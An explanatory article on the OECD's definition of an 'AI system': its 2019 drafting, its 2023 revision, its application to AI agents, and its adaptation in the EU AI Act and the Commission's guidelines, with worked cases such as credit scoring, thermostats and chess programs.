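# The OECD definition of an "AI system": its drafting, its 2023 revision and its use in law

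## The definition that the OECD's experts drafted in 2018 and 2019

The OECD's two-sentence definition of an "AI system" sets out which software its international principles on artificial intelligence (AI) cover. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose members are mostly wealthy market economies, adopted the principles on 22 May 2019 in a Recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding. The OECD announced that month that forty-two countries had signed up.

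In its March 2024 explanatory memorandum on the revised definition, the OECD states the limited goal of setting out what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and a number of national laws now also use versions of the definition to decide which software falls under binding rules. The OECD's Privacy Guidelines are a precedent for this, since they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

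*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than eighty regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of the official definitions derive from the OECD's. The paper accepts loose wording in a non-binding text but raises concerns about statutes that borrow it, because the boundary of a statutory definition determines who has to comply.

The Recommendation addresses its principles to "AI actors", which it defines as the people and organisations with an active role in the life cycle of an AI system. Widening or narrowing the definition of "AI system" therefore also changes who the principles are for.

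### Who wrote it

The AI Group of Experts at the OECD, known as AIGO, drafted the definition. According to the terms of reference for the OECD's expert network (OECD, 2024), the organisation's digital committee turned an informal group on national AI policies into an official body in early 2022. This body, the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, is also called AIGO. The abbreviation refers to the experts in documents from 2018 and 2019, but from 2022 onwards it usually refers to the Working Party, whose government delegates prepared the 2023 revision.

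According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of national delegates, agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, AIGO, to scope principles for AI. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The OECD's membership list includes officials from some two dozen countries, staff of IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the head of a privacy campaign group. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both AIGO and the committee it reported to.

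AIGO met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. In November it set up a subgroup to describe what an AI system is. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, moderated the subgroup, and AIGO approved its diagrams in February. The committee's government delegates then drew up a draft Recommendation from AIGO's output and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The OECD Council, the organisation's top decision-making body, adopted it in May.

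The drafters chose at the outset to define "AI system" rather than "AI". The OECD's *What is AI?*, a later blog post, explains that a system is "more tangible and actionable", especially for policy. The post illustrates the problem with using "AI" alone through optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text. Many people once considered this software AI. The general public no longer does, although its methods are still textbook AI.

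*The technical landscape*, the opening chapter of the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, says the description was meant to be understandable, technically accurate, technology-neutral, and valid over both short and long time horizons. To be technology-neutral, it had to cover both programs that follow rules written by people and machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data. The long time horizon was a reason not to list techniques, since any list would become outdated. These aims conflict somewhat, because a text that a minister can understand and that covers both rule-based programs and neural networks cannot explain in much detail how the systems work. The long time horizon proved the hardest aim to meet, and the OECD revised the wording after four and a half years, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content.

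### The agent model

The subgroup based its view of an AI system on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The book's central idea is the "intelligent agent", which is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The OECD chapter presents this idea in two layers.

The outer layer consists of an environment, sensors, operational logic and actuators. The environment is whatever the system can observe and influence. A real environment (physical, social or mental) is usually only partly observable, while a virtual one, such as a board game, is generally fully observable. Sensors collect raw data from the environment. For a given set of objectives, the operational logic uses those data to produce an output, which can be a recommendation, a prediction or a decision. Actuators use the output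 to change the state of the environment. Both sensors and actuators can be machines or human beings.

The inner layer shows the operational logic, which is built around a model. The model represents all or part of the environment. In model building, people can write the model by hand from expert knowledge, an algorithm can derive it from data, or the two methods can be combined. Model interpretation, which the chapter also calls model inference, uses the finished model to produce an outcome. Objectives and performance measures, such as accuracy, guide both processes. A model made of fixed rules may yield a single recommendation, while a probabilistic one may yield several, each with its own level of confidence. Because the diagram separates building from interpretation, it can describe both a hand-written expert system and a trained neural network, which differ mainly in how the model is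 built.

AIGO did not copy the textbook exactly. Sun and colleagues compare the two and find that "operational logic" is nearly the same thing as Russell and Norvig's "agent function", an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to an action. But Russell and Norvig keep that abstract function apart from the program that carries it out on a physical computer, and AIGO's version leaves the computer out. Taken literally, a self-driving car would consist of a radar, an engine and a mapping between them. The other departure is that in the textbook only some agents contain a model of the world, whereas AIGO put one in every AI system. (The OECD has since changed what it means by "AI model", more than once.)

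### Credit scoring, step by step

The chapter's first illustration is a credit-scoring system. Its objective is to assess whether applicants are creditworthy. In its environment, it observes whether people repay their loans and influences who gets a loan.

The system takes historical data on borrowers and their repayments as its machine-based input and a set of rules as its human-based input. During model building, an algorithm abstracts these inputs into a model, such as a statistical model of which kinds of borrower repay. Model interpretation begins when someone applies for a loan. The system runs the model on the applicant's details and produces a score, which the OECD's scheme classes as a recommendation about two options, granting the loan or refusing it.

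Someone or something then has to act on the score, such as a bank employee who reads it and decides, or a program that sends out refusals automatically. Either would be the actuator in the diagram, just as a clerk typing in an applicant's income would be the sensor. Lending the money changes the environment, and the new borrower's repayments can become data for the next model.

### Three wordings from one year

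Three versions of the definition date from 2019. One is in AIGO's paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, and a longer description is in *Artificial Intelligence in Society*. The Council adopted the third, a short one, and only that version has official standing.

| Element | AIGO paper, as quoted by Sun and colleagues | Longer description, OECD chapter | Adopted text, OECD Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
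| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of Objectives" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" |
| Outputs | recommendations, predictions or decisions | the same three | the same three |
| Effect | "capable of influencing the Environment by making" these outputs | outputs "influencing real or virtual environments" | outputs "influencing real or virtual environments" |
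| Step 1 | perceive environments | perceive environments | absent |
| Step 2 | abstract perceptions into models "manually or automatically" | the same, "in an automated manner (e.g. with ML, or manually)" | absent |
| Step 3 | use "Model Interpretations to formulate options for outcomes" | use "model inference to formulate options for information or action" | absent |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" |

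The word "human-defined" is missing from the AIGO paper's definition but appears in the other two. It was plausibly added after February 2019, while the committee was turning the experts' output into a legal text, but the dates do not prove this. The note that AIGO gave its approval in February is attached to the diagrams, not to the definition, and the OECD published the paper only in November 2019, six months after the Council had adopted the Recommendation with the word in it. The OECD removed the word from the official text in 2023.

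The larger difference is that the adopted text drops the three steps, so it describes what an AI system does but not how. Keeping the steps would have excluded little ordinary software, because by the chapter's own account a model may consist of deterministic rules that people wrote by hand. The second step is also oddly drafted, since its parenthesis includes manual work under "an automated manner". The US Congress left out the parenthesis when it used the phrase in a federal statute, which made its text narrower than the OECD's.

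The versions have also been mixed together since then. *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI* (Grobelnik, 2025), a set of slides by the subgroup's co-moderator, presents a combined text as the 2019 definition. The text begins with the adopted wording, including "human-defined", and continues with something very close to AIGO's three steps. It is therefore worth checking which version a citation of "the 2019 OECD definition" refers to.

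The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI drew on the same textbook but produced a different kind of definition. Its *A definition of AI*, published in December 2018 while AIGO was still at work, made perceiving, reasoning and "deciding the best action(s)" part of what AI is, whereas the OECD required only outputs that influence an environment. It also defined AI as a scientific discipline.

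### Is the scoring software an AI system by itself?

Sun and colleagues object that the agent model leaves this unclear. AIGO's paper describes an AI system as consisting of sensors, operational logic and actuators. Suppose that a bank's staff make the final decision on each loan. The scoring program then has no actuator of its own, so on a strict reading it is only part of an AI system. The diagram avoids that result by allowing human actuators, but the "AI system" then comprises the software and the loan officer, which is not what most people would understand by the term.

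The objection is sound against the agent model but much weaker against the adopted wording, which does not mention sensors or actuators. The scoring program is machine-based, the bank has set its objective, and a score is a recommendation. The only doubt is over "influencing", because a score changes nothing until an employee acts on it, and one could argue that the employee does the influencing. But recommendations always work through whoever follows them. If the machine had to bring about the change itself, the word "recommendations" would cover almost nothing. Another of the OECD chapter's illustrations supports this reading. An assistant for visually impaired people describes obstacles aloud, and the person decides how to move and "thereby influence the environment". The software therefore qualifies as an AI system without counting the loan officer as part of it.

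In the chapter's model, people may act as sensors and actuators, build the model, and even derive the outcome from it. By that description, a paper scorecard that a clerk fills in with a pencil would be an AI system. Only the term "machine-based" in the adopted text excludes it, and the Recommendation does not specify how much of the work the machine must do. A spreadsheet version of the scorecard, with weights that an analyst chose by hand, seems to meet every element of the 2019 text.

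The sentence on autonomy does not help to exclude it either. That sentence refers to "varying levels" of autonomy and sets no minimum, so close human control does not exclude a program from the definition. Sun and colleagues see this as the start of a lasting habit of dealing with human involvement by labelling the system as low in autonomy.

The boundary between the AI system and the loan officer makes little difference under the Recommendation. Its principles apply to "AI actors", which include organisations that deploy or operate AI, so they cover the bank on either reading. The boundary matters more under a statute that places different duties on the company that supplies the scoring software and the bank that uses it.

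## What the 2023 revision changed, notion by notion

The OECD Council adopted a new wording of the definition on 8 November 2023, after expert sessions on the text that ran from November 2022 to October 2023. In 2019 the Council had asked for a report on the Recommendation within five years. Member countries were already preparing that report, but they decided to revise the definition without waiting for the full report.

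The OECD post *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, written because the new text had drawn an unexpected number of comments on LinkedIn, gives the reasons for the revision. The definition had to stay technically accurate now that generative AI, software that produces text, images or video, was in wide use. The EU and Japan were also working on rules, and the OECD wanted the definitions to match. The explanatory memorandum, which the OECD published on 5 March 2024, goes into more detail. It interprets the definition but is not part of the Recommendation.

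"Machine-based system" stayed. Almost everything else changed:

| Notion | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input and inference | absent | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
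| Environment | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy and adaptiveness | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

### Objectives

The word "human-defined" did not fit language models well. The OECD points out that nobody explicitly programs the objectives of a system like ChatGPT. The model acquires them partly by imitating text that people wrote and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that such a system had no human-defined objectives and therefore fell outside the Recommendation.

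The memorandum distinguishes four kinds of objective, which may overlap in a single system (OECD, *What is AI?*). An objective is explicit when the developer encodes it directly, for instance as a formula that scores the system's results. Game-playing programs and simple classifiers have explicit objectives.

Objectives can also be implicit in rules. A driving system might contain the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." Its designer wanted the car to obey the law and avoid accidents, but the code need not state either aim. In a large language model, the objective is implicit in the training data, and the engineers may not know everything in that data. The last kind of objective is one that nobody fully knows in advance. The memorandum's example is a recommender system that gradually learns a user's preferences from their feedback.

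Since 2023, this part of the definition has excluded very little, because it is hard to think of useful software that has none of the four allowed kinds of objective. A payroll program, for example, has the implicit objective of paying people correctly.

### Input and inference

The text adopted in 2019 did not mention input or inference. The OECD added both to emphasize the role of input, which includes rules as well as data and can come from people or machines. People feed a system training data, knowledge, rules or code while building it. Once it is running, the input may be a camera image, a search query or a user's prompt.

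"Infers" has two senses here. In the use phase, after deployment, it means running the finished system on an input. The OECD's example is a program that recognises objects in pictures. The program passes the pixels of an image through a neural network, a very long formula of additions, multiplications and certain nonlinear operations, to produce a label for the object. Engineers routinely call this step inference, and the term does not imply that the program understands the picture.

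In the build phase, inference means deriving the model from data or other input. When the method is machine learning, engineers normally call this training. The OECD's post on the update explains "infer how to generate outputs" only in the use-phase sense. The memorandum extends the phrase to the build phase, which fits the words "how to". A program that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures has derived a way of labelling them, whereas a program with a hand-written formula only applies that formula.

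The choice of sense hardly matters for machine learning, since a trained network infers in both phases. It matters more for symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules. Some symbolic systems, such as decision-tree programs, learn their rules from data. In others a person supplies the knowledge, and the OECD regards that person as the source of part of the system's intelligence. The rest comes from the system's reasoning when it runs. Engineers gave Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, the rules of chess. These were enough for legal moves, but its good moves came largely from examining how the game might continue. Deep Blue counts as an AI system because of what it did during a game, regardless of who supplied its knowledge.

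The memorandum describes the phrase as "also" referring to the build phase, which suggests that inference in either phase is enough. Requiring inference in both would exclude many hand-built expert systems, which the OECD plainly means to include.

### Outputs and environments

According to the OECD, adding "content" did not bring any new systems under the definition. Text, images and video are technically a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a language model writes by predicting one piece of text after another. The added word means nobody has to make that argument to show that the definition covers these systems.

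A driver-assistance system shows how the three older kinds of output differ. It makes a prediction when it identifies a group of pixels in its camera image as a pedestrian. It may then make a recommendation, by sounding a warning to the driver to brake, or a decision, by applying the brakes itself. The same system can do all of this within a second, so the terms describe outputs and can't be used to classify systems.

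The OECD's post does not separately explain two smaller changes to this part of the text. The words "such as" turn a closed list into a list of examples, so an output that fits none of the four terms can still count. The word "can" has also moved. Under the 2019 text, a system qualified if it could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing" an environment. Under the 2023 text, the system has to infer, but its outputs only have to be capable of influencing an environment. This resolves the remaining doubt about the bank's credit-scoring program, since a score that nobody has read yet can still influence a loan.

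The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international texts. It also thought the contrast between "real" and "virtual" was misleading, because a system can take real actions in a virtual environment and receive real signals from it. A share-trading program, for example, works in a virtual environment but can lose real money.

### Autonomy and adaptiveness

In the memorandum, autonomy is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it. The 2023 text added adaptiveness, which usually refers to machine-learning systems that keep changing their models after initial development, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice.

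The OECD also rewrote the sentence because readers might have taken "operate with varying levels" to describe one system whose autonomy rises and falls. The new sentence compares different systems. Like the 2019 sentence, it sets no minimum, so it excludes nothing. A program that never changes after release can still be an AI system. The OECD describes adaptiveness as a feature of "an important group" of AI systems, which implies that others lack it.

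Adaptiveness matters more once the definition covers a system. The OECD points out that changes after deployment can invalidate the developer's assurances about safety and performance at release. Vouching for an adaptive system is considerably harder than vouching for a fixed one, because the developer would have to vouch for every future version, whatever data the system receives, instead of just one version. Automated tests can help if they run each time the system adapts, for example to check that a program certified as fair has not since become biased.

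### A chatbot and a thermostat

A chatbot built on a language model easily meets the 2023 definition. It runs on computers, and its objectives are implicit in its training data and in people's ratings of its answers. Its developers derived the model from text, which is inference in the build phase, and the model computes a reply from each prompt, which is inference in the use phase. The reply is content, and it can influence what the reader does or, if the chatbot is connected to other software, what that software does. The model's parameters may stay fixed after release, but the definition's second sentence allows for that. The chatbot would probably have qualified under the 2019 text too, though there would have been a dispute about whether its objectives were "human-defined".

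A simple digital thermostat that turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees is a harder case. It is machine-based and has an objective. It receives an input, the temperature, and produces an output, the decision to switch on the boiler, which changes a physical environment. It does this without anyone's help. The only element of the definition that could exclude it is "infers".

An engineer wrote this thermostat's one rule; no one derived a model from data. The thermostat could still be an AI system, because the memorandum accepts models that people develop by hand. The OECD describes inference in the use phase as computing an output by passing the input "through one or more models and underlying algorithms". If a single comparison with the number 20 counts as a model, the thermostat infers and is an AI system. The rule about the red traffic light has the same form, and the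 OECD gives it as an example from an AI system.

The definition is better read as excluding a simple thermostat. A driving system has to work out from a camera image that there is a traffic light and that it is red, whereas the thermostat has nothing to work out. But this reading rests on the ordinary meaning of "infer", since the OECD's texts give no threshold. The OECD says there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up, and heats the house in time, counts as AI wherever the line is plausibly drawn, because it derives a model from data. The EU AI Act's drafters wanted a firmer boundary and added their own exclusions.

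### Objections to the new text

The revision deleted "human-defined", but the OECD says one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development, even when the objectives are implicit. This responds to a worry some readers may have that the deletion weakens human responsibility. The OECD adds that the definition "intentionally does not address" liability, which it leaves to each jurisdiction.

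The tracing argument has two weaknesses. The memorandum accepts that engineers may not know what objectives their data contain, and knowing who started a project does not show who should pay when it goes wrong. The liability argument is stronger. A separate principle in the Recommendation makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, but it applies only to systems the definition covers. Deleting "human-defined" extends responsibility to more systems, because keeping it would have given developers of language models a way to avoid the definition and therefore the principle.

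The definition's breadth is a more serious problem. The memorandum's examples of systems with explicit objectives include planning algorithms and dynamic programming, a mathematical method from the 1950s that solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and combining the results. By that standard, much route-planning and scheduling software is AI. The OECD accepts this, arguing that a simple system can still carry risk, although it may be easier to prove safe. It expects those who apply the definition to add criteria that narrow it for their context, and to regulate some types of system more than others. It gives software that decides on public benefits as an example of a use that may raise more significant concerns.

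This answer is fair for the Recommendation, because its principles require little of a harmless scheduling program. But legislators who copy the definition without adding such criteria adopt its full breadth.

The third objection concerns the word "model". Sun and colleagues base it on two reviews. For the review of academic literature, they searched three databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They removed duplicates and papers about particular applications, which left 896, and included 37 of these in the final analysis. For the second review, they read more than 80 official and technical documents by hand, including key texts from the EU, the United States and China. Across both reviews they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model"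 and related terms, with some double counting.

They then traced "AI model" through three OECD texts. In AIGO's paper of 2019, a model was a representation of the system's environment, and a separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, the diagram put "AI model" where the operational logic had been, while the text went on describing a model as a representation. By 2024 the memorandum was calling the model a core component that makes inferences. Sun and colleagues count five senses of the term in the memorandum alone:

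- a component that an AI system uses to produce outputs from inputs;
- a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something, a definition taken from an international standard;
- a function from inputs to outputs, such as a decision tree or a neural network;
- a "world model", which predicts how the environment will change so that the system can compare possible actions;
- a policy or Q-function, as in "model-free" reinforcement learning. A policy gives an action for each situation, and a Q-function estimates the long-run reward of each action.

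Sun and colleagues think the OECD stretched the term to cover systems that have no model in the 2019 sense. They describe the resulting definitions as often conflicting. Some are compatible, since a neural network can be both a component and a function from inputs to outputs. The conflict is between a world model, which predicts an action's results, and a policy, which picks the action.

The memorandum acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist" and adopts one of them, the core component used to make inferences, but Sun and colleagues count four other senses in which it also uses the word. The definition of an AI system never uses the word "model", but the OECD explains "infers" in terms of models, so the ambiguity still affects the definition. If any function from inputs to outputs is a model, the thermostat's one rule is a model too, and the thermostat becomes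 an AI system. Sun and colleagues are more concerned about laws that place separate duties on suppliers of models and suppliers of systems, because the OECD's texts provide no stable boundary between the two.

### The 2024 revision and AI agents

The Council revised the Recommendation again on 3 May 2024, this time to update the principles. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the November 2023 definition of an AI system word for word. Its definition of the AI system lifecycle refers to building and adapting "model(s)", but it does not define a model. The next report on the Recommendation is due within five years of the 2024 revision.

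Since then the OECD has applied the definition to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps and use tools such as a web browser. Its staff presented the work in November 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. The paper maps existing descriptions of agents onto the elements of the 2023 definition.

PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, reports that all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs. Autonomy is also prevalent, while adaptiveness and influence on an environment appear often but not always. Only four sources mention data or input, and the sources frequently leave inference implicit. They usually describe an agent's output as an action, which is not on the OECD's list of outputs. The definition still readily covers agents, because an action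 results from a decision, which is on the list, and the list has been non-exhaustive since 2023.

The paper distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which includes forming goals independently and reasoning over the long term. Its example is the thermostat, which operates independently but cannot reason about goals. This shows that a thermostat has little agency, but not whether it is an AI system.

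The OECD also distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post on the paper, describes agentic AI as generally consisting of several coordinated agents that divide a task and work on it for longer, with little supervision. Each agent can meet the definition of an AI system, and so can the group. The definition has no rule for whether to count them as one system or several, which could matter when different companies supply the agents.

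*Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory and industry texts that include the OECD's principles, criticises how public bodies describe agentic AI. It argues that legal definitions confuse what a model can do with the architecture built around it, and attribute deliberation to software that predicts the next piece of text. The second criticism is partly justified for the agent paper, which, according to PPC Land, describes inference in agentic systems as moving towards "deliberative reasoning". It is largely unjustified for the 2023 definition, because the OECD explains "infers" there as a computation. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with organisations about how they develop, use and govern these systems.

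## How the EU AI Act separates AI systems from ordinary software

The EU AI Act sets binding rules for developing, selling and using AI in the European Union. Its rules on AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1). Most of that definition matches the OECD's 2023 text, but the EU's legislators also wanted a boundary between AI and other software, which the OECD had declined to draw.

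### From a list of techniques to one sentence

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal defined an AI system as software that used at least one technique listed in an annex and generated outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase also used in the OECD's 2019 text. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The list made it clear whether most software counted as an AI system, but very often it did, because a great deal of ordinary business software uses statistics or optimisation.

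National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, wanted a narrower definition. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft in which an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Council's agreed position of 6 December 2022 kept "infers" and dropped the annex. It named only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, leaving out the statistical group. A recital, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, excluded systems that automatically execute rules written solely by people.

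The European Parliament instead adopted a definition on 14 June 2023 that stayed close to the OECD's 2019 wording. It mentioned neither techniques nor inference, so a simple thermostat would have met it.

The negotiators settled the Act in early December 2023, a month after the OECD adopted its revised definition. They used the OECD's new sentence as the broad definition in the Act's article and narrowed it in recital 12 with the EU Council's exclusion of human-written rules. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 history of the EU definition by Trincado Castán, which describes a dispute between supporters of a "broad" definition and supporters of a "narrow" one.

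### Which words the EU used first

| Phrase | First of these EU texts to use it | First official OECD definition to use it |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Parliament, June 2023 | May 2019 |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Parliament, June 2023 | May 2019 |
| "content" as an output | Commission, April 2021 | November 2023 |
| "such as" before the outputs | Commission, April 2021 | November 2023 |
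| "infers" | Council draft, November 2021 | November 2023 |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Parliament, June 2023 | November 2023 |
| "physical or virtual environments" | Parliament, June 2023 | November 2023 |
| "adaptiveness after deployment" | final Act | November 2023 |

"Content" is the clearest case of the EU using a term before the OECD. The Commission used it two and a half years earlier, and the OECD has said it wanted its revision to match the EU's rules. "Infers" also appeared in the Council a year before the OECD's expert sessions on the revision began, although the OECD's longer description of 2019 already used the term "model inference".

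The dates are weaker evidence for the origin of the two phrases that Parliament published in June 2023. The OECD's sessions were already under way and ran until October, so Parliament could have taken the phrases from an OECD draft. The EU most likely took "adaptiveness" from the OECD, since the word appears in none of the three institutions' opening positions.

### Autonomy becomes a condition

Article 3(1) repeats the first sentence of the OECD's 2023 definition and adds two clauses. The system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD had put autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence that does not exclude any system from the definition, and had dropped "operate with varying levels" because the phrase could be misread. The EU kept the older phrase, so Article 3(1) combines OECD wording from 2019 and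 2023.

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to interpret the Act's definition. The European Commission first published them in February 2025, days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

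The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. An element may be present while developers build the system and absent once it is in use, or the reverse. Autonomy and inference are necessary, but adaptiveness is optional because the word "may" precedes it in the definition.

The threshold for autonomy is low. Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the European Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that waits for someone to type in data still qualifies if it works out its output by itself. Even a pocket calculator would pass this test, so moving autonomy into the main clause changed the definition's wording more than its scope.

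The EU text also distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose". In the guidelines' example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. The distinction matters because the provider's intended purpose helps determine whether the Act treats a system as high-risk, which brings heavier duties.

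In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, a September 2026 workshop paper, Villalobos-Quesada found that six of the definition's seven elements exclude very little. Tax calculators and rule-based spell checkers, for example, are machine-based, have objectives and produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The distinction between AI systems and ordinary software therefore depends almost entirely on the seventh element, inference.

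### Recital 12 and the meaning of "infers"

Under recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", the phrase from the Slovenian draft. Machine learning can provide that capacity, as can logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which reason from facts and rules that people have encoded. The recital also says the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

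A medical expert system seems to count as both an AI system and ordinary software, since doctors supplied every rule in it. The two passages are consistent if "execute" and "infer" mean different things. A payroll program applies each rule as written, whereas an expert system combines many rules and may reach a diagnosis for a set of symptoms that none of its authors considered. The distinction is workable, although a payroll program with enough interacting rules can also produce results its authors didn't expect.

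In its guidelines, the European Commission is less consistent about when inference has to happen. It first places inference in both the build phase and the use phase, as the OECD does. It then says that "infers, how to generate outputs" should be understood as referring to the building phase. That reading suits a neural network, but in a hand-built expert system people do most of the work in the building phase and the program draws its inferences afterwards. The Commission accounts for such systems by describing them as ones that "learn from knowledge", which stretches the meaning of "learn".

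### The four excluded groups

The guidelines accept that some systems infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition, because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. They describe four groups:

- Aids to mathematical optimisation make an established method of calculation faster or approximate it. One example is a weather simulation in which a machine-learning component estimates turbulence or the physics inside clouds.
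- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions that people wrote. The examples include a database query for last month's buyers of a product, a standard spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending how to improve them.
- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb that find a good solution when an exact one would take too long. The example is a chess program.
- Simple prediction systems perform no better than a "basic statistical learning rule" would, such as always forecasting the historical average price of a share.

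Some of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with what the guidelines count as AI. The excluded optimisation group includes a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth, yet the guidelines treat a program that uses machine learning to estimate energy consumption as an AI system. Both learn from past data to forecast demand. The main difference is that the satellite example has "similar performance to established methods", but Article 3(1) does not refer to performance.

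### Six hard cases

The table compares the guidelines with the OECD's documents. The OECD does not directly classify some systems, because it describes a continuum between AI and other software.

| System | OECD documents | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained spam filter | AI system: it derives a model from data | AI system: an example of supervised learning |
| Medical expert system with hand-written rules | AI system: people supply the knowledge and the program reasons with it | AI system in one passage, but another mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" |
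| Minimax chess program | AI system, by analogy with Deep Blue | Outside, as a classical heuristic, although search methods count as AI techniques |
| Logistic regression for credit scoring | AI system: a statistical credit model is one of the OECD's own illustrations | Unclear |
| Spreadsheet with formulas set by hand | Unclear: no threshold for "infers" | Outside, unless it has AI functions |
| Forecast that repeats last week's average | Unclear: an average is a very simple model derived from data | Outside, as simple prediction |

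A minimax chess program searches several moves ahead. The search is based on the opponent always choosing the reply that is worst for the program, and the program picks the move whose worst outcome is best. Because it cannot search to the end of the game, it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a hand-written formula.

The European Commission's guidelines exclude a chess program that uses minimax, partly because it can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data". That reason would exclude expert systems too. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that enable inference, and minimax is a standard search method. The list repeats most of the logic-based group in the annex that legislators deleted from the draft Act, and takes "search and optimisation methods" from the annex's statistical group.

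The chess example is better seen as a mistake. One could argue that the program falls outside the definition because of its heuristic scoring formula, not its search, but a program that searched with an exact formula would be no more of an AI system. The example has little effect on chess, which the Act hardly regulates, but a supplier of software that uses similar search to assign shifts or plan deliveries could rely on it to argue that its product is also excluded.

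Logistic regression is the case with the most at stake, because lenders have long used it and the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. The program multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds the results to get a number z, which it converts into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An algorithm finds the weights by fitting the formula to data on past borrowers. The 2021 annex clearly covered the method, at least as a statistical approach.

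The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Villalobos-Quesada thinks the passage probably excludes only tools that speed up the calculation of a regression, though some lenders may read it as excluding regression itself. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, and regression is not an optimisation method, though fitting one usually involves optimisation. But the next sentence of the guidelines says that "those models" have the capacity to infer and yet do not go beyond basic data processing, which again makes it unclear whether regression itself is excluded.

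Villalobos-Quesada tested the definition on SPIDeRR, a logistic regression tool that estimates from an online questionnaire whether someone has a rheumatic disease. Researchers chose the questions, and training set the weights. Once the tool is in use, the weights will stay fixed, and a person could in principle do the calculation by hand. The paper finds that the tool clearly meets four elements of the definition and lacks adaptiveness, but it reaches no firm conclusion on autonomy or inference.

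The guidelines resolve more of this case than the paper suggests. The tool computes its own output after a person enters the answers, which the European Commission considers enough autonomy. Its weights were derived from data, which counts as inference in the building phase, and the Commission does not require inference in both phases. Unless one of the exclusions applies, SPIDeRR is an AI system, and so is a credit score built in the same way. It remains unclear whether logistic regression counts as a "basic statistical learning rule", a term the guidelines do not define.

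### Age, performance and human involvement

The guidelines suggest that long-established use could indicate that a system only does basic data processing. This suggestion would help the credit-scoring industry, but long use is weak evidence because a method's age has no bearing on whether it infers. The guidelines call early medical expert systems, which are decades old, a "prominent example" of AI. If age counted, today's neural networks would also stop meeting the definition once they had been in use long enough.

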